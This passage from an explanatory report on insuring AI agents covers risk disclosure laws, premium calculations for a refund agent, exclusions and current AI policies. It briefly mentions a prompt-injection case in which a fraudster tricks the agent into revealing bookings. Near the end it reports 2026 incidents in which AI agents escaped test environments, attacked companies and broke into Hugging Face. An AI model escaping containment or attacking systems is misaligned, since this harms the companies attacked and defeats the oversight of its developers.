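Investors might still value the figures on energy and computing power, which directly affect a developer's profits. For insurers, the main gap is the rate of failure in real use. Tomei and colleagues mention error rates and counts of data breaches as possible metrics, but neither is among the seven targets. The indicators that AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board are closer to what an underwriter needs. They include the largest payment an agent can make, how quickly it can make payments, how many institutions share its model, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake.

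Tomei and colleagues accept that disclosure has drawbacks. They suggest that developers follow the example of drug companies, which tell investors about their trial methods and milestones while patents protect their products. They also want lighter duties for small companies, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a start-up's 13% operating margin into a loss of 7%.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role that outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act does not require an independent audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

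The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An underwriter could use the published plans to compare developers, but could not calculate a probability from them. Incident counts would be more useful, but the individual reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027.

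Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

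*Frontier AI Auditing* rates the European code as fully covering misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and the laws of California and New York as fully covering only information security. But most of the information disclosed under the European code goes to regulators, so an insurer that wants it will have to ask the developer for a copy, and can refuse cover if the developer says no.

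### What earlier assessors got right and wrong

Trout and colleagues offer Underwriters Laboratories as a model. Insurers were worried about fires from electricity, then a new technology, and in 1894 they backed the laboratory to test electrical products. Insurers would have to pay if a product that passed the tests burned down a building, so they had good reason to want strict tests. They could also charge more for buildings with untested equipment, or refuse to cover them.

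The laboratory became an established part of American industry, and manufacturers still seek its mark. The number of fires it prevented is hard to estimate because electrical codes and engineering improved over the same period. Its task was easier than AIUC's because a tested cable stays much the same for years, and inspectors can visit the factory to check that new cables match it.

Credit rating agencies had weaker incentives to rate accurately. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Before 2008, banks selling bundles of mortgages could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating, and a few large banks supplied much of that business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors bore the losses, and Standard & Poor's and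 Moody's paid settlements of about $1.4 billion and $860 million only years after they had earned the fees.

The rating agencies' failure on mortgage securities had causes beyond who paid them. Manufacturers also came to pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests, and ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better under the same payment system. Mortgage securities were new, and the agencies had little experience that would have exposed their mistakes. Falling house prices could ruin thousands of these securities at once, and the agencies did not have to cover the losses.

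Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance failed in another way, because raters disagreed about the same companies. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters in 2022 and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores, compared with more than 0.9 between the main agencies' credit ratings. More than half of the disagreement arose because raters measured the same quality differently. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Most of the rest arose because raters chose to include different qualities.

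Investors pay for much of the ESG rating business, yet the scores are still unreliable, so changing who pays is not enough. ESG ratings are also harder to check than credit ratings, which can be compared with whether the bond defaulted. Tomei and colleagues blame inconsistent ESG metrics for "greenwashing", and hope that standard AI disclosures will prevent similarly misleading claims about safety. Standard metrics would make assessors agree more often, but they could still all be wrong, as the credit rating agencies were before 2008 despite agreeing closely. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create "correlated false confidence".

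For everyday refund errors, AIUC-1 could earn trust the way Underwriters Laboratories did. The travel company has about 50 paid losses a year, so if certification halved its errors, its insurer would probably see the difference within a year or two. Shared failures are more like the mortgage securities. If 1,000 certified companies use one model, and certification cuts the chance of a disastrous update from 2% a year to 1%, the average wait for such an update rises from 50 years to 100. Insurers would have to decide what the certificate was worth long before they had enough claims to check.

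## Setting a premium and writing the policy

The travel company can now show an insurer its test results, a loss estimate and perhaps an AIUC-1 certificate. Before working out a price, the insurer has to decide whether to quote.

Underwriters, who make this decision, need to know what the agent can do as well as how often it fails. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and whether the person in charge of it can explain its main safeguards. They also mention a "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, use private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes.

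The refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up bookings and pays out money, so it does all three. A fraudster could write a message that tricks it into revealing someone else's booking. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a very similar combination needs better controls before insurers offer any cover. The insurer might therefore refuse to quote until the company restricts the agent to the booking of the customer it is talking to.

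### Is the agent insurable?

Insurers judge new risks by conditions based on a list Berliner published in 1982. In short, an insurer must be able to estimate the losses, and customers must be willing to pay the premium. The losses should also be accidental, largely independent of one another and limited in size. The Geneva Association (2025), which does research for insurers, rated generative AI against the full list. The worst problems it found were the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and how much less insurers know than their customers. It acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and they cover a whole technology, so they may not fit a particular product. For example, the average loss is not a problem for a refund agent if it is only $4,000.

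The company's test gives the insurer a rough but usable estimate of 50 paid losses a year from everyday errors, with a range of 10 to 146. The 2% chance of a faulty update isn't based on any comparable test.

Both kinds of loss are accidental in the sense that the company doesn't want them. But the company can be almost certain of some everyday losses each year, and insurance is an expensive way to pay for those. If 30% of the premium goes to the insurer's expenses and profit, the company would pay about $286,000 a year to get back $200,000. A loss also stops being accidental if the company knows about a fault but keeps the agent running.

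Independence of losses is the condition that AI agents are most likely to fail. Kunreuther (1998) recalls in *Paying the Price* that the great New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. Everyday refund errors, like ordinary house fires, happen mostly independently, but a faulty update could affect every company that uses the model. Among the hard cases they examine, Leung and colleagues consider only the reliance on a few foundation models to be a truly new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many.

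Nothing in the technology limits the cost of a faulty update, so the insurer would have to limit its own share in the contract.

For Xu and colleagues, the last condition is met when expected claims, a charge for rare large losses, the cost of safeguards and the insurer's administrative costs add up to no more than the benefit to the customer. The insurer has to calculate the premium to find out whether the refund agent meets this condition.

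### A premium for the refund agent

Suppose the company wants full cover with no deductible. Its expected loss is $260,000 a year, but in one year in 50 a faulty update costs it $3.2 million. The insurer holds enough money to pay for the worst year in 100, which also costs $3.2 million. The premium provides $260,000 of that, and investors provide the other $2.94 million. They want a 10% annual return, or $294,000.

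Expenses and profit take 30% of the premium, so the other 70% has to cover the expected loss and the cost of capital:

premium = ($260,000 + $294,000) ÷ 0.7 = about $791,000

This is three times the expected loss, and comes to 79 cents per conversation. The company would pay this price if it were the insurer's only customer. It would also pay this price if the insurer had 1,000 similar customers and a faulty update always struck all of them together, because the insurer would then need $2.94 million for every policy in the same year.

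If a bad year affects only some customers, the same capital can stand behind many policies. Suppose pooling cuts the capital to a fifth, or $588,000 per policy. This would be enough if faulty updates hit about 22% of customers in the worst year out of 100. The capital then costs $58,800 a year:

premium = ($260,000 + $58,800) ÷ 0.7 = about $455,000

The travel company has the same agent and expected loss in both cases, and pays about $336,000 more only because its bad year coincides with other customers' bad years. If the updates of 1,000 customers failed independently, the premium would be even lower, at about $376,000.

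Correlation can also affect whether insurance is worth buying. If the company could raise $2.94 million itself at the same 10%, bearing the risk would cost it $554,000 a year, which is less than a $791,000 policy but more than a $455,000 one. A company might still pay the higher price if it couldn't raise the money or if its business partners insisted on insurance.

These premiums are calculated as if the estimates were exact, but underwriters charge more when a risk is uncertain. In a survey that Kunreuther describes, underwriters priced earthquake cover for a factory. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, the average premium was 1.43 to 1.77 times as high as when they agreed. These ratios come from only 54 responses and concern earthquakes rather than software. A similar markup would raise the $455,000 premium to between $651,000 and $806,000, so uncertainty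 could add as much to the premium as correlation does. Better testing would reduce the uncertainty about everyday errors, but not about updates.

### A general premium formula

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that an insurer could apply to many different agents. They call it schematic, meaning that it shows which things matter and leaves the exact numbers to the insurer:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

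- **Severity** is $4,000 for the refund agent. Where AI claims are scarce, insurers can use the cost of similar mistakes by people. A chatbot that copies protected text, for example, creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so.
- **Probability** is the chance of a loss per unit of activity. For the refund agent it is the tested error rate of 0.1% multiplied by the 5% of errors that cost money, or one paid loss in 20,000 conversations.
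- **Exposure** is the number of conversations, 1,000,000 a year. Insurers usually estimate activity from a company's revenue or size, but Trout and colleagues would rather use records of AI usage from the model provider, much as some car insurers use driving data. Usage can jump when a company moves from a trial to full service. If the travel company's conversations tripled after it bought the policy, its everyday losses would rise from $200,000 to $600,000 a year.
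- **System specifications** raise or lower the price according to how the agent works and what safeguards it has.
- **Sector** adjusts for where the agent works. An error in financial services can bring in regulators, so the same agent costs more to insure there than in a shop's stockroom.
- **Accumulation loading** is a multiplier for losses that could strike many customers at once.
- **Profit margin** is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit. In the worked example, the 30% covers expenses as well.

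The first three terms multiply to $200,000, the cost of everyday errors. If the system and sector terms are both 1, the accumulation loading has to be 2.77 to produce the $791,000 premium, or 1.59 to produce the $455,000 one.

Some of these factors overlap, so the insurer could count the same safeguard twice. Suppose the company adds a safeguard that halves the agent's wrong promises. A new performance evaluation should find half as many errors, which lowers the estimated everyday losses to $100,000. If the insurer then takes 25% off under system specifications for the same safeguard, it will count on only $75,000 of losses and charge too little. Trout and colleagues praise performance evaluations for measuring a particular system, including its safeguards. The insurer could avoid most of the double counting by using the specifications term only for things the evaluation doesn't measure,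 such as how quickly staff can restore an earlier version of the model. It also needs to avoid counting sector twice, since sector affects severity too.

The accumulation loading has a more serious flaw, because a rare shared loss doesn't depend on everyday errors. If the company halves those errors, a multiplier of 2.77 halves its premium to about $396,000. But the faulty update would still cost $3 million, and the insurer would still need $2.94 million of capital. The correct premium is about $649,000, so an insurer using the formula would undercharge by $253,000.

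Xu and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate charge for the tail:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a percentage loading on ordinary losses, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for rare ones. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to single runs of an agent, but an insurer could also apply it to a full year. The travel company's worst 5% of years cost $1.4 million on average, and halving its everyday errors hardly changes that figure.

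The formula still doesn't measure how many other customers would suffer losses in the same year, because the travel company's own losses look the same either way. The insurer has to account for that in λ. λ would need to be 21% to cover the $294,000 cost of capital in the first premium, but 4.2% would be enough after pooling. Xu and colleagues accept that updates that fail for many customers need separate treatment, such as limits, exclusions or reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

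### Discounts for safer systems

Insurers have long priced individual safeguards. In 1865 the president of Boston Manufacturers, a mutual that insured textile mills, inspected a mill and offered to renew its policy at the old price if the owner added another pump. Kunreuther explains that without the pump, the mill would pay an extra 1¼ cents per $100 of cover.

A more elaborate system dates from 1915. Its present-day version, the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, scores American communities out of 105.5 points on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply. Property insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents, based on the agents' safeguards, monitoring and test results, and on how well the company manages them. But the fire schedule mostly grades services that a building's owner shares with the whole town.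 The closest equivalent for the travel company would be a score for its model provider, based on things such as how carefully the provider releases updates.

Discounts can be large where insurers inspect each customer. Trout and colleagues, citing Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for strong security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. These are the largest reported differences, and many customers get nothing similar. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a study of cyber insurers' pricing in which many policies charged a flat rate and only the more sophisticated ones took account of security controls.

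Two changes would justify a discount for the refund agent in the worked example. If the risk stands alone, halving the everyday errors cuts the fair premium by 18%, from $791,000 to $649,000. Checking 20 conversations a day instead catches a faulty update after one day rather than 22, and cuts the premium by 61%, from $791,000 to about $309,000. The daily check lowers the premium more because it shrinks the rare loss that makes the insurer hold so much capital. The insurer should offer the larger discount only if it can confirm that somebody does the check every day and has the authority to stop the agent.

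### Deductibles and moral hazard

Suppose the insurer agrees to a premium of $309,000 because the company does the daily check. The check takes two minutes per conversation, which at $40 an hour costs the company nearly $10,000 a year. Without insurance, the check would reduce the company's expected loss from faulty updates by about $57,000 a year, well above its cost. Once the company has full cover, that saving goes to the insurer. If the company then drops the check to save $10,000, the insurer will be covering a $791,000 risk for $309,000.

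This is moral hazard, and insurers usually respond by leaving the customer with part of the loss. One way is coinsurance, in which the customer bears a fixed share of every loss. If the travel company bore 10%, the check would save it $5,700 a year, still less than the check costs. If it bore 20%, the check would save it $11,400 a year and be worth keeping.

A deductible works similarly, but the customer pays the first part of each loss. Some scholars say that deductibles don't control moral hazard, because the customer has no insurance for that part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues in response that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour, partly because people respond at thresholds. The coinsurance example has such a threshold at about 17%, where the company's saving equals the cost of the check. An insurer that doesn't know what the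 check costs could easily choose a share that is too small.

The insurer can instead make the daily check a condition of cover and ask for records of it. That deals with the problem directly, but only for precautions the insurer has thought of. Such a condition can also make the cover less dependable, since a company that misses a few days may find out after a large loss that the insurer won't pay.

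### Adverse selection and a choice of policies

Moral hazard affects how customers behave after buying cover, while adverse selection affects who buys it. Suppose half the companies that want insurance are careful and have 25 everyday losses a year, while the other half have 75. At $4,000 per loss, their expected everyday losses are $100,000 and $300,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it will base its price on the average of $200,000. The careful companies may decide that this is too expensive and leave. The insurer would then pay out an average of $300,000 on each remaining policy after allowing for only $200,000. Basing the price on $300,000 would cover the claims but leave the careful companies uninsured.

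The insurer can get some idea of which companies are careful by offering them a choice, an approach that Kunreuther credits to the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. For example, it could take $50,000 off the premium of any company that accepts a deductible of $1,000 per loss. A careful company would pay $25,000 in deductibles and save $25,000 overall, while a careless one would pay $75,000 and lose $25,000. Companies that turn down the offer are therefore more likely to be careless, and the insurer can charge them more.

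This works only if companies know how risky they are. Kunreuther points out that adverse selection doesn't arise when customers know no more than the insurer. A travel company that has never tested its agent may not know which group it belongs to.

In a Geneva Association survey, companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already had serious incidents with it, tended to be more interested in insurance. This hints that riskier companies are more likely to seek cover, but heavy users also have more to insure, and an insurer can ask about both usage and incidents before it quotes. The greater danger comes from risks that a customer knows about and the insurer can't easily check.

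### Limits, aggregation clauses and exclusions

The table compares four versions of the policy, assuming that the risk stands alone and everyday losses are exactly $200,000 every year. In practice those losses vary, so the insurer would need somewhat more capital. The deductible applies to each wrong promise separately, and every loss is at least $1,000.

| Version of the policy | Expected cost to the insurer | Capital | Premium | Company's own losses in a year with a faulty update |
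|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $260,000 | $2.94 million | $791,000 | Nothing |
| Deductible of $1,000 per loss | $195,000 | $2.2 million | $594,000 | $800,000 |
| Limit of $500,000 a year | $206,000 | $294,000 | $336,000 | $2.7 million |
| No cover for faulty updates | $200,000 | None | $286,000 | $3 million |

The $500,000 limit lowers the insurer's expected cost by 21% but the premium by 58%, because the insurer no longer needs to hold capital for a year with $3.2 million in losses. The limit also reduces moral hazard, since a company that would have to pay the other $2.7 million itself has good reason to keep checking its agent. But in such a year, when the company is most likely to need help, the policy would pay less than a sixth of the loss.

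The deductible reduces the insurer's workload by more than the table shows. If most everyday losses cost $1,000, as in the earlier breakdown, the company would pay for 45 of the 50 in full, and the insurer would handle only the other five.

Deductibles and limits both depend on what counts as one loss. Policies usually include an aggregation clause, which combines related losses into one. Suppose the policy has a deductible of $1,000 and a limit of $1 million, both per loss, and the faulty update leads to 750 payments averaging $4,000, or $3 million in total. If each payment counts as a separate loss, the company pays $750,000 in deductibles and the insurer pays $2.25 million. If they all count as one loss, only one deductible applies, but the insurer pays no more than the $1 million limit and the company pays the remaining $2 million.

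Such disputes can involve billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues give the example of whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, but this helps little when one model misleads customers in many countries over three weeks. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies spell out what links losses. For the refund agent, the policy could count all wrong promises that result from one model update as a single loss.

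Exclusions remove a risk from the policy and therefore from its price. Trout and colleagues think the most workable way to control accumulation risk today is to exclude losses from failures of the underlying foundation model, including hallucinations. If the travel company's everyday wrong promises count as hallucinations, this exclusion could remove the $200,000 of everyday losses as well as the $3 million loss from the update, leaving very little to insure. The company needs narrower wording, such as an exclusion for errors that begin with a provider's update and affect many of its customers.

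Even with narrower wording, someone has to find out what caused each loss. A wrong promise might come from the model, from the company's badly written refund rules, or from both. Trout and colleagues accept that finding the cause is often impossible without proper technical records. An insurer that excludes model failures should therefore require those records from the start. Otherwise, it will lower the premium without knowing how much risk it has removed.

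Definitions matter for the same reason. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues find this definition workable for an exclusion, but it covers both simple chatbots and autonomous agents. A policy that insures AI needs to separate the two, so that insurers can charge more to cover an agent that can pay refunds than a chatbot that only explains the refund rules.

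## What insurers cover and exclude today

Insurers wrote the standard wording of most current business policies before generative AI came into wide use, so many policies don't mention AI. A typical policy names the harms it covers and lists exceptions. If an AI system causes one of those harms and no exception applies, the policyholder can argue that the insurer has to pay. Silent coverage depends on arguments like this, and a company may not learn how strong its argument is until it makes a claim.

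According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a directors and officers policy may cover a company when investors sue it for overstating what its AI can do, and a cyber or property policy may cover losses when a logistics platform fails and disrupts supplies. The travel company's professional liability policy might similarly cover its refund agent's wrong promises, although the company has never paid extra for that cover.

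An older policy might also pay nothing. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the case. The claims weren't about generative AI, but the ruling is an example of a large company finding that its old policies don't cover a new kind of lawsuit.

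Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused losses under policies that never mentioned hacking, Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with some types of policy in January 2020. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. For now each insurer decides for itself, and the law firm Fenwick finds that insurers more often exclude AI losses than agree to cover them.

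### The exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk, introduced three optional standard exclusions for general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the full wording:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims.
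- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. They would make little difference to the travel company's refund losses, because general liability insurance mostly doesn't cover purely financial harm anyway. They would matter if the agent told a customer with a nut allergy that an in-flight meal was safe and the customer became ill.

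The word "responses" in the forms' definition of generative AI, read literally, might include the score that a fraud detection model gives a transaction, though few people would call such a model generative AI. A simple chatbot that follows a fixed script falls outside the definition because it isn't trained on data. Air Canada never said what kind of chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, so an insurer with this exclusion would have had to find out to know whether it applied.

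The phrase "arising out of" may broaden the exclusions further. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), courts read it as requiring only some causal connection. Suppose an employee of the travel company uses a chatbot to write directions to a tour's meeting point, the directions send a customer to the wrong place, and a car hits the customer waiting there. The driver and the employee both contributed to the injury, but the insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

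The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that no leading case has tested the new AI exclusions. Disputes over how they apply could take years to resolve. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

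An exclusion can also take away a company's insurer-paid legal defence. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that general liability insurers typically pay defence costs on top of the policy limit. A company with a $1 million limit could therefore lose both $1 million of cover for damages and the payment of its legal fees.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions than those in the standard forms. W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover the mismanagement of employee benefit plans. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, and to a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. In an errors and omissions policy, it would remove cover for the travel company's everyday refund errors as well as for the faulty update. Hamilton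 Insurance Group has used a similarly broad phrase, "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse.

CSIS objects that under Berkley's wording, a claimant's lawyer could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. Allegations already matter in liability insurance, but in a way that protects the policyholder, because an insurer usually has to defend its customer against a covered claim even if the claim turns out to be false. Under Berkley's wording, a false allegation about AI could instead leave a company paying its own lawyers.

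### How many policies contain an exclusion

State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, according to The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (April 2026). Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, most of them using the three standard forms.

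These figures measure permission to exclude AI losses, which some insurers may never use. AIG filed for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to apply it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers usually add exclusions when a policy is renewed, so the number of affected customers will become clear only gradually. McMullin expects most types of policy to end up with some version of an AI exclusion, but thinks competition will make some insurers hesitate.

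CSIS also reproduces a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or about 80%, as "excluded". This overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Employment insurance, for example, wouldn't pay for a damaged building whether or not AI was involved. The number of risks that no policy covers would be a better measure.

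### What a company can learn from an exclusion

Suppose the travel company's professional liability insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal. The company would then bear its expected loss of $260,000 a year, and the whole $3 million if a faulty update goes out, but it would learn nothing about how likely those losses are. The insurer would add the same wording whether a company's agent errs in 0.01% of conversations or 1%, and it may not have asked the company about AI. The Lloyd's Market Association's survey found that insurers collect little information on how their customers use AI.

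The exclusion also doesn't show why the insurer added it. The insurer may expect heavy losses, or it may have no idea what to expect. It may also accept the travel company's own risk but worry about a model failure that hits hundreds of its customers at once. The travel company could reduce the expected losses by repairing its agent, but it can do almost nothing about a widespread model failure.

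A company whose insurer excludes its refund agent should ask what it would cost to buy back that cover, even if it doesn't intend to pay, because a quote is more useful than the exclusion alone. If another insurer offers to cover the agent for $400,000 a year, it presumably expects to pay out less than that on average. If the offer requires a daily cap on the agent's payments, the company also learns which safeguard the insurer values.

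An exclusion removes moral hazard, because the company bears its own losses again. But it could leave customers worse off if the company runs out of money, because no insurer would compensate them.

### Policies that name and price AI losses

The market for affirmative coverage is small. The table shows four of the best-known sellers, with details from CSIS. The Testudo details also come from *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, in which Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, describes the policy before its launch. A dash means neither source gives the detail.

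| Seller | What triggers a payment | Highest limit per customer | Check before cover | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level | – | Munich Re has evaluated at least one insured system itself | Munich Re |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, other inaccuracies or breaches of regulations | $25 million | – | Chaucer and Axis Capital, through Lloyd's |
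| Testudo | Somebody brings a claim during the policy period over harm from generative AI's output | – | No audit | Insurers at Lloyd's, according to the plan before launch |
| AIUC | Liability for an AI agent's failures | $50 million | AIUC-1 certification, with new tests every quarter | – |

What triggers a payment makes a large practical difference. Under a policy like Munich Re's, the travel company and the insurer might agree on a maximum error rate of 0.2%. If a faulty update raised the rate to 25%, the insurer would pay without any customer having to sue. Testudo's policy covers financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and leaked data, but only when somebody makes a claim. If the travel company compensates unhappy customers before they complain, it may have to bear that cost itself.

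Insurers also differ in which companies they cover. Testudo planned to insure businesses that use other companies' AI systems, but not vendors that sell AI products or adapt foundation models for a particular use. The travel company could therefore apply, but the vendor of its AI agent could not. By contrast, the generative AI cover that AXA XL added to its cyber policy in October 2024 is for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. The excluded companies are often the ones that know least about the AI they depend on.

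Newer entrants include Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, which all sell standalone policies. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven existing product lines. This may reach more businesses than standalone policies, because customers get the cover without having to look for it.

PYMNTS reports that standalone policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The ranges don't show which premium buys which limit, so the travel company can't use them to judge whether a $455,000 quote is fair. Neither PYMNTS nor CSIS reports premiums for any of the four policies in the table, or how many claims the sellers have paid. Without claims figures, outsiders can't tell whether the policies are profitable, overpriced or too narrow to pay out often.

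Product descriptions are also a weak guide to what a policy will pay. Leung and colleagues used public materials to compare 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They accept that a stricter test based on contract wording would find far less cover. They also found that sellers emphasise different risks. Munich Re concentrates on declining model performance, Armilla on hallucinations and wider liability, and the cyber insurer Coalition on deepfakes.

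### Cyber insurance after the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. Rooprai and Saini found that most cyber insurers responded by clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, without adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policy still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that it is developing new cover.

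For the travel company, this approach would probably cover losses from a fraudster who tricks the refund agent into revealing other customers' bookings. It's less likely to cover losses when the agent uses its normal access to pay a refund that nobody was owed. If an agent makes a costly decision while working as designed, some insurers may treat it as a non-cyber event. Parts of the industry are also discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many organisations.

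CSIS describes a review, written with input from about 700 heads of information security, that advised companies to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

CSIS thinks insurers have responded to the incidents mainly with exclusions, citing Verisk's confirmation that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. But Verisk confirmed this on 10 July, 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the admission can't have prompted the drafting. Rooprai and Saini's interviews are better evidence of how cyber insurers reacted, although executives who sell cyber policies have an interest in sounding reassuring.

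Clearer policy wording doesn't make AI risk easier to price. A Gallagher Re analysis cited by CSIS found that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in about 10 hours, down from more than two years in 2018. Developers have also restricted access to some of their most capable models, so insurers can't test the systems that could cause the largest losses.

### Insurance for OpenAI and Anthropic

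The companies that build the leading models have trouble buying enough insurance. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was five times that amount, $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds. For more established risks, such as property damage, a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover.

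Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity (capital that insurers are willing to put at risk) for model providers. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers are already reluctant to cover lawsuits over harms far smaller than the catastrophes some experts fear.

Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some of their risks. A captive requires its parent to set money aside, and it can buy reinsurance from outside insurers. Without reinsurance, it doesn't transfer any risk outside the company. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then lost a $1 billion lawsuit, its shareholders would bear the whole loss.

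An outside insurer can demand safeguards or refuse to renew a policy, but Trout argues that a captive isn't independent enough to restrain the company that owns it. Trout would prefer AI developers to insure one another through a mutual, which would profit from finding out how careful each member is.

### Two views of the retreat

Insurers defend exclusions as a reasonable response to a risk they can't yet measure. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude an unfamiliar exposure may refuse to insure the customer at all. On this view, an AI exclusion lets the travel company keep its cover for everything else. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective products before anybody noticed, so that one mistake led to thousands of identical claims.

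Insurers can also point to the growth in American lawsuits over generative AI. The cumulative number rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS attributes to Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. The increase is less alarming than it looks, because a cumulative total can only rise and this one counts claims rather than payments.

CSIS accepts that each insurer is acting reasonably but argues that together they are slowing the use of AI. Many businesses won't buy from a supplier that can't show proof of insurance, so CSIS calls an activity that nobody will insure "effectively prohibited". Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most large ports required that insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

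A tanker without insurance couldn't unload, but no similar rule stops the travel company from running its refund agent and paying for the mistakes itself, which weakens the comparison. The danger is greater for a small vendor whose customers insist on insurance. CSIS makes a plausible forecast but gives no figures comparing the use of AI before and after the exclusions, which only began to take effect in January 2026.

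John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By contrast, CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect fears about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as one did for cyber risks. The cyber market took about 20 years to develop, which CSIS considers too slow for AI.

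CSIS proposes four interventions by American governments:

1. **An incident database** at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. **A working group of state and federal officials** to recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the resulting gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
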